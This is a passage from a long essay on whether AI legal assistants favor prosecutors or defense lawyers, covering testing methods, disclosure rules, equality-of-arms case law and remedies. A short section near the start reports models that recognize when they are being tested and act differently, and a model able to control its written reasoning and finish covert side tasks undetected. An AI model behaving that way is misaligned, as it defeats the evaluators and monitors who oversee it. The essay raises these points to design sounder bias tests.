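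A vendor could object that a side gap only reflects the opinions of whoever made the list. Defense lawyers and prosecutors may never agree on how strong an argument is, in which case nobody can say that two arguments are equally strong.

Testers can check how much the experts' loyalties affect the result by repeating the matching with only the defense lawyers' ratings and then with only the prosecutors'. If the assistant favors the prosecution with both sets of ratings, the experts' loyalties are an unlikely explanation. If the favored side changes with the ratings, the test has mainly measured the disagreement between the experts, and the testers should report that.

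The problem is harder when all the experts share an assumption. If local judges routinely accept weak excuses for prolonged stops, experts on both sides may rate the argument about the twelve minutes as weak. An assistant that buries the argument would then look fair. The side gap measures how far an assistant departs from experienced lawyers' judgment, which may itself be unfair to one side.

Many useful comparisons depend less on the list. A law office can run two products on the same files, or test one product before and after an update. Testers can also compare the versions of a file that differ only in the crime. A questionable rating affects both halves of each comparison, so it is less likely to explain a difference between them.

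### New versions and models that recognize a test

A published result may describe a product that has since changed. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. By November 9, it had announced the next upgrade in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A legal vendor can also change its search index or instructions without changing the model.

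Building the files and rating the arguments takes the most work, but testers can reuse both. If they run the same files after each update, differences in the files' difficulty largely cancel out, so they can measure a change between versions more precisely than the gap between sides. The grading also has to stay the same. Anthropic notes that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it updates its evaluations. Testers should also keep some files private, because a vendor that has seen them all could improve its score without improving the product.

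A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because of evidence that it can tell when it is being evaluated. If a legal assistant covers both sides more carefully because it recognizes a test, the test will understate the gap in ordinary work.

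Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably solve this problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Testers can instead make the test look like normal use by sending realistic files from ordinary accounts over several weeks, mixed in with other requests. If confidential material is suitably protected, offices on both sides could also let testers grade drafts from past cases. The arguments in those drafts would be harder to match, but the assistant would have produced them for real clients before anyone had planned a test.

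## Who must disclose what: vendors, lawyers and prosecutors

Testing an assistant for side bias helps lawyers only if the results are published, and nobody is clearly required to run such tests or publish the results. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* finds no federal framework in the United States for the use of AI in court. Existing duties come from rules on lawyers' conduct, court orders, the rights of the accused and laws on AI products. Most address invented citations, leaked secrets or discrimination, so they would only by accident expose a tool that favors one side.

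### What lawyers must know about their tools

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 1.1, lawyers must be competent, and under comment 8 they should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Mart takes this to mean that lawyers must understand how the algorithms in their legal databases work. But lawyers can't learn which side an assistant favors if nobody has measured it.

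ABA Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies the Model Rules to generative AI. It expects lawyers to review AI output before filing it and to correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority. The duty to correct omissions comes closer to addressing salience bias than most guidance does, but it is hard to carry out. Checking the citations in a draft doesn't reveal a missing decision, so the lawyer has to research the question again some other way, which uses up much of the time the assistant saved.

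Later guidance mostly repeats that the old duties still apply. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) states that AI creates no new ethical duties, even when it works as an agent. In January 2026, Colorado became the first state to amend its conduct rules for AI, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). A new comment lists the rules that AI use can implicate, including those on candor and bias, but the bias rule concerns prejudice based on traits such as race or gender, so it doesn't cover an assistant that favors prosecutors.

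California may go further. *California bar proposes rule requiring lawyers to verify every AI output* (LawNext, 2026) describes amendments that were still far from final, and *Public Comment Sought on Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct* (Montgomery, 2026) announced a second round of comments in June. The State Bar's reasons for the changes include "outdated, incomplete or nonexistent legal authorities" in court filings (quoted in ABA Journal, *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*). "Incomplete" could cover omissions, but requiring lawyers to verify output would do little to uncover them.

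### When an assistant buries an adverse decision

Adverse authority is a binding legal source that goes against a lawyer's client. Model Rule 3.3(a)(2) requires lawyers to disclose directly adverse authority they know of to the court if the opponent hasn't cited it.

Suppose the driver in the oxycodone case asks the court to exclude the pills, and the prosecutor has an assistant draft the State's opposition. An invented appellate decision, binding on the trial court, held that ten minutes of questioning after a written warning made a traffic stop unlawful. The defense lawyer has missed it. The prosecutor files the opposition without it, and whether this breaks a rule depends on how deeply the assistant buried the decision:

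| What the assistant did | What the prosecutor knew | Candor, Rule 3.3 | Competence, Rule 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the decision in the last paragraph, which the prosecutor read and cut | Knew of it | Violated | Not the main issue |
| Listed it 14th of 20 sources, which the prosecutor never opened | Probably didn't know of it | Probably not violated | Doubtful |
| Never found it | Didn't know of it | Not violated | Depends on whether careful research would have found it |

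The harder an assistant makes it to notice an adverse decision, the harder it is to show that a prosecutor broke the candor rule by not disclosing it. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* (2019) notes that the rule seems not to cover lawyers who miss a case through negligence, and that knowledge is hard to prove. In an Alaska case, the defense attorney who failed to cite a leading decision had been the attorney of record in it. Evidence that a lawyer knew of a decision is rarely that clear. An assistant's logs could show that a decision appeared on the prosecutor's screen, but not that the prosecutor read it.

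Extending the rule to negligence would close this gap. Susan Saab Fortney, a law professor interviewed for the article, opposes this because of the problems of proof, and because the duty arises only after the other side has also failed at its job. Her second reason is weaker when both sides use the same assistant. If two lawyers working independently each miss a decision 20% of the time, both will miss it in 4% of cases. If both rely on one assistant that misses it 20% of the time, and neither checks further, both will miss it in 20% of cases.

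The candor rule also lets lawyers choose what to emphasize. Under a comment to the rule published by the D.C. Bar, a lawyer need not give a disinterested account of the law but must recognize pertinent authorities. A prosecutor who cites the adverse decision in the last paragraph has therefore met this duty, even if that paragraph attracts little attention.

### Courts that require lawyers to disclose AI use

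Many courts now require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, to verify what it wrote, or both. *Parity in Practice* (Clark, 2026), a white paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, reports such requirements in nearly two dozen jurisdictions. A tracker run by the law firm Ropes & Gray lists 190 entries under disclosure or verification.

In *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas adopted a rule for civil and criminal cases, effective that September. A party that files a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, and the judge can order the lawyer to identify which parts were prepared with AI. A party that files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no part of it was prepared that way.

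Other orders require more:

- In the Western District of Texas, a standing order by Judge Ernest Gonzalez (2026) requires lawyers to certify that they have verified the AI-assisted parts and that their AI use has not exposed confidential information.
- A standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2025) requires them to name the tool.
- The Denton County District Courts' *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI research among generative AI systems, so lawyers there can't assume that a legal product is exempt.

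Judges enforce these rules. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), a judge in the Northern District found that a lawyer had failed to disclose AI use in a response to a motion. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) notes that the sanction was not for fake citations. Spiegel's *News Roundup* (2026) mentions that a Wisconsin court sanctioned an elected district attorney over AI use in a case where local rules required disclosure.

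Naming the tool would be the most useful of these requirements for detecting bias. If researchers later found that a product gave the defense less help, lawyers could identify the filings it had affected. The other requirements are less useful because a certificate of accuracy covers only what is in the document, and a disclosure that AI helped doesn't show what the AI left out.

The Texas rule also applies only to briefs. A federal judge found that it did not cover a complaint, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024). A charging memo is an internal document that no court receives, so a prosecutor could follow an assistant's advice on every charging decision without having to disclose anything under this rule.

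### "Defense by ChatGPT"

A criminal case in the same district shows how an opponent can use such a disclosure. Koebler (2026) reported it for 404 Media in *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*. Khalwinder Bhengura, a 70-year-old Indian immigrant, was accused of lying about his citizenship, registering to vote illegally and voting illegally in 2024. In October 2026 a jury found him guilty on two of the three counts. His lawyers say it was a misunderstanding and that he speaks little English.

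The defense disclosed in some of its filings that it had used a generative AI tool to help prepare portions of them. Government lawyers ran several filings through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and submitted the results as exhibits. The results were mixed, but the government told the court that the case had "turned into defense by ChatGPT". It said it was trying to "economize" on its responses because the defense appeared to be generating its motions almost entirely with AI.

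Judge Mark Pittman also criticized the defense. He wrote that its filings "subtly bend the law" with "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless arguments" that AI had clearly generated.

The defense lawyers dispute this account. One of them, Mario Herrera, had four days to prepare for trial while the lead attorney was in the hospital, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), a summary of the 404 Media report. Herrera said he had reviewed and edited everything, and that the government had not identified any false citations. He also pointed out that Pangram can't determine whether a brief gets the law right.

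The government had a legitimate complaint if the motions were frivolous, because AI makes weak motions easy to write and they still take time to answer. But whether a motion is frivolous depends on its arguments, which an AI detector doesn't assess. The disclosure made the accusation easier, since the defense had already admitted to using AI, but it didn't cause everything that happened. The government could have run Pangram on any filing, and the judge objected to the quality of the arguments as well as to their source.

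None of this showed whether the tool favored a side. If AI weakened the lawyers' advocacy, as the judge thought, the tool might have written equally poor briefs for the government, or it might have helped the government more. To find out, someone would have to know which product the lawyers used and give it the same file from the government's side.

The case also gives other defense lawyers a reason not to disclose AI use, because an opponent may use the disclosure against them. But in the Northern District, a lawyer who used AI and stays silent makes a false certification, which the rule penalizes. Judges could reduce this problem by giving an argument the same weight whether or not the lawyer used AI.

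### Confidentiality and the accused

A defendant's conversations with an assistant can reveal much more than the briefs that disclosure rules affect. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) decided whether prosecutors could read such conversations. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense after learning he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

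Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff rejected the claim for three reasons:

1. Claude is not a lawyer.
2. The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
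3. Heppner did not write to Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. His lawyers had not told him to use it, so what mattered was whether he intended to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims providing any. Rakoff called this a closer question.

Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. Heppner had also entered information from his lawyers, and Rakoff held that he lost any privilege over that information by entering it.

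The work product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation, did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff acknowledged that another judge in the same district had taken a broader view of the doctrine. He also left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer directed the client to use the tool, since the tool might then function like a professional working for the lawyer. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* contrasts the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected AI-assisted work product.

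A defendant who runs a paired-side test for bias alone on a consumer account creates a record of the prosecution's best arguments. Given the ruling, a court might let prosecutors read it. Defense lawyers should therefore run such tests themselves, preferably on closed or invented files.

Confidentiality rules can also give one side information about the other's tools. In *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Review Criminal Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of West Virginia ordered defense lawyers to get the government's written consent before putting sensitive material from the prosecution's evidence into any AI tool. Sensitive material includes information about confidential sources, other people's medical records and unrelated private messages. The lawyers must identify the tool and certify that it does not train on the material, expose it to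 unauthorized people or keep it after the case ends.

The court had good reasons for the order, since a witness could be in danger if a public system absorbed a name from the file, and nobody can reliably remove information from a trained model. But the order restricts only the defense. The government learns which assistant the defense uses without disclosing its own, and the order sets no standard for when the government may refuse consent. Government lawyers can mishandle confidential material too. According to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026), the Justice Department's ethics office revealed in November that it had referred two department attorneys for potential discipline. The issues included giving confidential documents to a public AI platform and misleading a judge about how AI errors got into a filing.

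### When AI ranks exculpatory evidence low

Exculpatory evidence tends to show that the accused is not guilty or deserves a lesser punishment. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold favorable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, even if they acted in good faith. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court added that prosecutors have a duty to learn of favorable evidence known to the police.

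Prosecutors have started to use AI on large volumes of evidence. R Street's *Due Processing* reports that the district attorney in Montgomery County, Texas, uses it to summarize handwritten documents and large social media datasets. Clark quotes the Vanderbilt Project on Prosecution Policy, which found it "often unclear how accurately and fairly these tools complete the task at hand."

Suppose the State charges the driver in the oxycodone case with intent to sell, and police have a suspected dealer's phone, which holds 20,000 messages. A prosecutor has an assistant rank the messages by how strongly they connect the driver to drug sales, and reads the top 2,000. In the message ranked 11,000th, the dealer complains that the driver never sells anything and only takes the pills for back pain. The assistant has followed its instructions, but the prosecutor never sees the message and the defense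 doesn't know it exists.

The ranking does not excuse nondisclosure under *Brady*, because the State had the message and the prosecutor's good faith is irrelevant. In this respect, *Brady* is stronger than the candor rule. But it is enforced mainly after the fact, when somebody has to find the message and persuade a court that there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. If the driver has pleaded guilty, probably nobody will look. The ABA's ethics rule for prosecutors, Rule 3.8(d), covers only favorable evidence "known to the prosecutor", so it has the same gap as the candor rule.

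Prosecutors could read a random sample of the messages that the assistant ranked low, but this wouldn't reliably find a single decisive one. If they read 600 of the 18,000 low-ranked messages and found nothing favorable, as many as about 90 (0.5%) could still be favorable. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular message, they would have to read 17,100.

A second search from the defense's perspective would be more effective. The prosecutor could instruct the assistant to find anything that suggests the driver did not sell drugs, had a lawful explanation or was less responsible than charged. An assistant with a salience bias may still do worse on this search than on the first. The prosecutor could roughly estimate how many exculpatory messages it misses by planting a few beforehand. The office should keep the instructions and the full ranking so a court can later see how it searched.

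Prosecutors could instead give the defense everything. That would prevent suppression but leave the defense to find the message, possibly with an assistant that has the same weakness. In 2009, a federal appeals court found no *Brady* violation in the case of the Enron executive Jeffrey Skilling, although the government had turned over several hundred million pages. The court noted that the government had provided a searchable database and pointed out important documents. The West Virginia order leaves the government's duty to produce exculpatory evidence unchanged, but requires the defense to get the government's consent before searching some of that evidence with AI.

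Researchers don't appear to have measured how often AI review omits or obscures exculpatory evidence. But one memo in the charging study left out the police report's statement that the suspects had paid for the goods, even though the report was short and the statement was easy to find.

### What vendors must publish

The European Union's AI Act places extensive duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. A research assistant that a private lawyer uses for a client is outside this category, because the lawyer is not a judicial authority and does not act on behalf of one.

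The Act may cover some prosecutors' tools. Its separate category for law enforcement includes authorities that prosecute crimes, and applies to systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. So a prosecutor's evidence tool could be high-risk while the defense's research assistant is not. A vendor that sells the same assistant to courts and lawyers would have to meet the high-risk duties for the courts' version.

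The EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination, and to tell users how accurate the system is. Since a fair trial is a fundamental right, a regulator could argue that these duties cover a bias toward one side. But the Act does not explicitly require vendors to report results for each side. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

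US procurement rules address political bias. An executive order from July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A leaning toward prosecution that a model picked up from police reports would not be intentional or clearly ideological.

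In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents from vendors, such as a model card, which describes how a model was built and tested. These rules apply to the Justice Department's purchases, but not to state and local prosecutors, who handle most US criminal cases, or to private defense lawyers. The method could still be useful elsewhere, because any prosecutor's or public defender's office can make test results a condition of purchase.

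### A disclosure by side, version and date

Mart called for companies to disclose how their systems rank results. A disclosure of test results would answer the question more directly, and a vendor could publish it without revealing any code. It might look like this, using the invented results from the tests described earlier:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.2, with its search index as of October 1, 2026 |
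| Test date | October 5, 2026 |
| Case files | 60 New Jersey drug and weapons cases |
| Arguments surfaced for each side's lawyer | Defense 65.0%, prosecution 77.5% |
| Side gap | −12.5 points (95% confidence interval about −22 to −3) |
| Decisive points found in long files | Defense 68 of 100, prosecution 80 of 100 |
| Who matched the arguments | Two defense lawyers and two prosecutors |

It should also report results for the no-role prompt and for order and length, as well as the grader's error rates for each side.

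A defense lawyer who learned that an assistant misses 32 of 100 decisive defense points would know not to rely on it alone and to search again. A prosecutor would learn that the same product might understate weaknesses in the prosecution's case. Publishing the results would also give vendors a reason to fix the problem, since they compete for customers on both sides.

The results would soon be out of date, as vendors could object, but putting a date on each one would at least let readers tell when it no longer applies.

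An average can hide opposite biases on different legal issues. An assistant that favored the defense by 20 points on searches and the prosecution by 20 points on sentencing could show an average gap of zero. The disclosure should therefore report results for each major legal issue separately, although this requires many more test files. Small vendors may not be able to afford that, so a bar association or a group of public offices could build one set for everyone.

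Prosecutors could also use the results to learn what their opponents tend to miss. But a large prosecutor's office with access to the product could run the test itself, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage lawyers who can't afford to run it.

Legal liability may be the strongest deterrent to disclosure. A convicted defendant could cite a published gap as evidence that the defense lawyer relied on a defective tool, and customers could sue the vendor. If disclosure is voluntary, vendors with poor results will probably not publish them, and some will avoid testing at all. Requiring testing and disclosure in public contracts would prevent this for the products that prosecutors and public defenders buy. This would be easier to adopt than a law covering every legal product, and it would start with tools the state uses against people.

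Publication would also change lawyers' duties. A defense lawyer who relies on an untested assistant can plausibly say that nobody knew it overlooked defense arguments. Once the vendor publishes the gap, it becomes a specific risk that the lawyer should know about under comment 8, and relying on the assistant alone would be much harder to defend as competent work.

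## Equality of arms when both sides use AI

Publishing an assistant's side gap helps only lawyers who can afford a different assistant. A separate question is whether the accused has a right to tools as good as the prosecutor's. European human rights law comes closest to addressing it.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg derives the principle of equality of arms from the right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to legalblog.ie's *Equality of Arms [ECHR]*, each party should have a reasonable opportunity to present its case and evidence without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent, though the equality need not be absolute. Article 6(3)(b) adds that the accused must have "adequate time and facilities" to prepare a defense. In 2019, the Court applied these rules in two cases where investigators had used software to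 search huge collections of data, and in both it ruled that the defense had enough access.

### Two cases about searching the prosecution's data

*Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* concerned four men convicted in Iceland after the bank Kaupþing collapsed. The prosecutor had gathered an estimated 20 million emails, along with hard drives and recorded calls. Investigators searched this material with a program called Clearwell and tagged the documents that matched their keywords. They selected some of the tagged documents for an investigation file and gave the trial court about 6,300 pages from that file. The defense could read the investigation file but could not search the larger collections or get a list of the tagged documents.

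The Court saw little wrong with withholding the full collection from the defense. Prosecutors didn't know what was in it either, and the defense had not named anything it hoped to find, so the Court called the proposed search a "fishing expedition". But it said the defense should in principle have a say in the criteria for relevance.

The Court was more concerned about the tagged documents, because prosecutors had reviewed and discarded them without involving the defense or a judge. Another search would have been fairly simple, and refusing one would in principle raise an issue under Article 6(3)(b). Six of the seven judges still found no violation on this point, partly because the defense had never formally applied for a court order or proposed its own keywords.

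Judge Pavli dissented. He compared the demand for specifics to asking the defense for the exact location of a needle in a haystack, and wrote that the defense's searches would have been no more of a fishing expedition than the prosecution's. He also pointed out that Icelandic courts had already refused to provide lists of documents matching a keyword. He thought prosecutors in such cases should give the defense comparable search tools by default. He has the better argument on the full collection, since prosecutors could search it whenever they had a new idea, even if they had read little of it.

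The second case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Rook v. Germany* (2019), concerned a retail executive convicted of taking bribes. Police had recorded about 45,000 phone calls and seized some 14 million electronic files. They put 28 call transcripts and about 1,100 of the electronic files into the case file. Rook's lawyer received a copy of all 14 million files in May 2012, but needed a program that cost €4,031.72 to read them. The trial court refused to pay because it thought a man with three lawyers could afford the program, but suggested that it might decide differently for a defendant who could not. In September, police supplied a version of the files that free software could open. The trial court gave its judgment three and a half months later.

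The Strasbourg judges unanimously found this sufficient. They held that the defense needed an effective opportunity to identify the relevant calls and files, not time to go through every one. To read all 14 million files between September and the judgment, the defense would have had to read about 130,000 a day, so the ruling makes sense only if the defense can search them.

If the right depends on an effective search, it should also depend on how well the search works for the defense. Neither judgment had to consider this. A keyword search for "warning" returns the same files whoever types it, but an AI assistant judges what is relevant and may do this better for one side. The Court's point about criteria could apply here too, and prosecutors could let the defense add its own instructions before they tell an assistant what to look for in 20,000 messages.

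Access to data may also help little without the skill to use it. De Arcos Tejerizo warns that the expertise needed to analyze digital evidence may widen the gap between prosecution and defense at the International Criminal Court.

### The American minimum

US constitutional law mostly sets a minimum for the defense instead of comparing it with the prosecution. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a convicted defendant must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness and that there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors.

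Two later Supreme Court decisions show how this might apply to an assistant that buries an argument. In *Kimmelman v. Morrison* (1986), a lawyer did not move to exclude evidence in time because he had not asked to see the State's evidence before trial. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), a lawyer hadn't looked up the law, so he didn't know he could get more money for an expert and hired one he considered inadequate. The Court found both lawyers' work deficient. A defender who reads only an assistant's memo and overlooks the twelve extra minutes in the oxycodone case might fail the same standard.

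Courts judge a lawyer's work against prevailing professional norms. If most defenders in a county rely on the same AI assistant, overlooking the issues it leaves out could come to look normal.

*Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) comes closer to a right to tools. It requires the state to give a defendant who cannot pay access to a psychiatrist when sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial. In *McWilliams v. Dunn* (2017), the Court said this expert must be independent enough of the prosecution to help the defense effectively. By analogy, a defender could request funds for evidence-review software, or for an expert to examine the prosecutor's software, and could object to a tool that favors the state. But *Ake* doesn't guarantee parity, because the Court said that a state need not buy a poor defendant everything a richer one could afford.

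### Who has what in 2026

Prosecutors in Salt Lake County, Utah, use AI to review body-camera video. In KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, District Attorney Sim Gill gives the example of five officers responding to a 45-minute call and producing nearly four hours of recordings. The software makes searchable transcripts and flags moments worth watching. The office also uses AI research tools that can examine opposing arguments, but Gill says it doesn't use AI to write motions or make substantive legal decisions.

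Elsewhere, both sides have access to AI. Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026) reports that the district attorney's and public defender's offices in Ventura County, California, both see advantages and drawbacks in using it. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) describes a plan to reduce record court backlogs in England by introducing AI legal assistants in the Crown Courts, which try serious crimes, and AI tools for judges.

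*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports on 14 interviews, held between March 2025 and March 2026, with 16 current or former US public defenders and one investigator. Ten of the 17 (59%) had not used AI for work. This isn't a national rate, because few of the lawyers the researchers contacted agreed to take part and six of the 17 were law professors.

The participants described cost, office rules, confidentiality and poor results as barriers. One lawyer who takes public defense cases in Washington State couldn't afford Westlaw and relied on Fastcase, which came free with bar membership. Two others said prosecutors hand over some sensitive evidence only if the defense agrees not to put it into AI systems, which rules out even automatic transcription. Nine participants found current AI output unhelpful or unreliable for their work.

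Even so, 16 of the 17 were eager to use AI to make sense of the evidence that prosecutors turn over, and three said their offices already used commercial tools for this. The 17 saw less use for AI in legal research, and the least in courtroom work and strategy.

In *Parity in Practice*, Clark describes defender offices that have gone further. Kentucky's public defenders use JusticeText to search body-camera footage. They reported saving hours per case and finding contradictions in police statements more efficiently. Los Angeles County's defenders worked with Amazon on a system meant to cut manual data entry from documents by up to 85%. New Jersey's office has an internal drafting tool, is testing Westlaw's CoCounsel and is developing a searchable bank of its own briefs.

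These examples don't show how large the gap between prosecutors and defenders is nationally. But Clark argues that adoption is uneven, and that many defender offices and solo lawyers lack both the large systems prosecutors are trying and the expertise to challenge those systems' output in court.

### A duty to use AI

Clark concludes from this imbalance that defenders have an ethical obligation to use AI, and that failing to do so could lead to incompetent representation. Clark starts from the rules on competence and diligence. If prosecutors can process a phone's messages in hours while a defender takes weeks, the defender may miss critical evidence.

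Clark's detailed argument supports a narrower duty. Clark writes that lawyers must understand what tools exist, how prosecutors use them, when to object and whether a comparable tool would help their own clients. A lawyer could do all of this and still reasonably decide not to use a particular product. Clark also warns against maximizing AI use, and concedes that the ethics rules may demand technology that underfunded defenders can't afford.

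A duty to understand an AI tool's risks is narrower than a duty to use AI and easier to defend, especially where nobody has tested the available tools for side bias. It gives a lawyer reason to ask the vendor for the tool's side gap. If the duty were only to use AI, a lawyer could satisfy it with an assistant that gives little prominence to the defense's best argument.

### Closing the access gap but not the leaning gap

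AI could put the defense at a disadvantage in two ways. An access gap exists when one side has an assistant and the other doesn't. A leaning gap exists when both sides have the same assistant but it helps one of them more.

Take the invented assistant that surfaced 65% of defense arguments and 77.5% of prosecution arguments. Suppose that without it, each lawyer would find half of their own side's arguments:

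| Who has the assistant | Defender finds | Prosecutor finds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lawyer | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Only the prosecutor | 50% | 77.5% | −27.5 points |
| Both lawyers | 65% | 77.5% | −12.5 points |

Giving the defender the same assistant closes the access gap but leaves a leaning gap of 12.5 points. The defender does better than without AI but is now behind the prosecutor. A European court could ask whether this is a substantial disadvantage. An American court applying *Strickland* would ask only whether the defender's work was good enough, and the assistant has improved that work.

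The case for giving defenders AI despite a leaning gap is strongest where they have almost no time. The interview study cites Utah defenders with as many as 525 misdemeanor cases each and Louisiana defenders with as many as 1,000 clients. If the Utah cases all came in one year of 1,800 working hours, the lawyer would have less than three and a half hours for each. Watching the video from Gill's single police call would take longer. Without software that finds most of the important moments, this lawyer would realistically not watch the video at all.

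AI can narrow the overall gap between prosecutors and defenders even if it favors prosecutors somewhat, most plausibly in evidence review. A defender can check a timestamp in seconds by watching the clip, but checking that the software hasn't missed anything takes far more work. The interview study notes that verifying the citations in a motion might take two hours, while verifying a search of 200 hours of video is much harder. Defenders may also lose the time they save if officials respond by assigning each of them more cases.

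### Will the opponent find what the assistant buries?

In adversarial systems, the opposing lawyer is a traditional safeguard against one-sided work. If the prosecutor's AI assistant makes an argument easy to overlook, the defender may still raise it. This safeguard is weaker when both lawyers miss the same things.

If each lawyer's assistant misses a given argument 30% of the time, both miss it in 9% of cases when the misses are independent and in 30% when the lawyers share one assistant. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation between the misses, ρ:

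**Chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)**

If each assistant's miss rate p is 30% and the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.5, both miss the argument in 19.5% of cases. That rate would be 9% if their misses were independent and 30% if they always missed the same arguments, so a correlation of 0.5 removes about half the benefit of independence.

Lawyers also read the file themselves. If each lawyer independently catches half of what their assistant misses, the share of arguments that both sides miss falls to 2.25% with independent assistants and 7.5% with a shared one, which is still more than three times as high. Automation bias would raise both figures by lowering the share that lawyers catch.

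Even the 9% figure is too low for many defense arguments, because it includes only cases where both lawyers miss the argument. If the defender misses the twelve minutes and the prosecutor notices them, the prosecutor might drop the case, but generally has no duty to write the defense's motion. The duty to disclose exculpatory evidence doesn't help here, because it covers facts the defense doesn't have, and the defender already has the police report. If prosecutors in this position act on the problem one time in three, the accused still doesn't benefit from the argument in 23% of cases, even when the two sides' assistants are independent.

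The safeguard works better for arguments that one side makes. If a defender's assistant buries the State's reply about the driver's consent, the prosecutor will probably raise it, and the defender can respond. But neither side can be relied on to raise an argument that would help its opponent.

Researchers don't appear to have measured how often two legal assistants bury the same argument. Some evidence suggests that different tools return different material. Mart, for example, found that only about 7% of cases appeared in all six search engines' results. Such differences are a nuisance for a lawyer who wants one reliable answer, but they protect against both sides missing the same material.

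Other evidence, such as the overlap in what different models keep in summaries, suggests that the models have similar blind spots. Products with different names can also run on the same model. Clark notes that CoCounsel launched on OpenAI's GPT-4 and now uses Anthropic's software for its agents, and that OpenAI backs the legal company Harvey. A switch of supplier could therefore make two rival products more alike without either lawyer knowing.

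Both sides' assistants can also miss the same fact because the file omits it. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, writes that US police departments are beginning to use AI to draft incident reports from body-camera audio. If the draft leaves out when the officer finished the warning, neither side's assistant can find the delay in the report, however different the assistants are.

Equality of arms offers little help here, because it compares the parties with each other. Sidhu's doctoral thesis on the principle has a section headed "Shared Deprivation of a Procedural Right: No Disadvantage". On that reasoning, two lawyers who both overlook the twelve minutes are equal, even though only one of them has a client who may go to prison because of it. The accused would have to rely on the separate right to adequate facilities, or on *Strickland* in the United States.

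### When the case ends in a plea

Opposing lawyers test each other's arguments only when a case is contested, and most US convictions come from guilty pleas. In the oxycodone case, the prosecutor's memo and the defender's memo may be the only analyses of the traffic stop. The judge who accepts the plea checks that the driver understands it and that the facts support the charge, but doesn't normally look for grounds to exclude the pills.

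A shared blind spot also affects the terms of the plea. If both memos describe the search as probably lawful, the prosecutor has no reason to offer more lenient terms and the defender has no reason to ask for them. The lawyers see their agreement as independent confirmation, although both memos reflect the same assistant's assessment.

Correcting the mistake later is difficult. Someone must first notice the twelve minutes, and a guilty plea usually gives up the right to challenge the search. Under *Hill v. Lockhart* (1985), a driver who blames the lawyer's advice must show a reasonable probability that, with competent advice, they would have refused the plea and insisted on a trial.

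### Remedies for a leaning gap

The easiest remedy is to have the assistant write an opposing brief automatically. Whenever a prosecutor requests a charging memo, the assistant would also write the strongest case against charging and place it before the recommendation. In the Korean verdict study, a model that leaned strongly toward guilt changed many of its verdicts after a second copy of itself argued for the defense, which suggests that an opposing brief could help. An opposing brief also works before a plea, when no human opponent has challenged the case.

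An opposing brief can recover only what the model can find. If the search returns no decisions on prolonged stops, the brief may omit them too. A model with a leaning gap may also write a weaker brief for the defense than for the State, so testers would need to measure the briefs as well as the memos.

A second assistant could find arguments that the first one missed if the two miss different things. An office that chooses the second assistant by the vendor's overall accuracy score may therefore pick the less useful one. Suppose the office's current assistant misses 30 of 100 test arguments. Product B finds 80 of the 100, but only 12 of those 30, so the pair still misses 18. Product C finds only 70 of the 100, but 24 of those 30, so the pair misses six.

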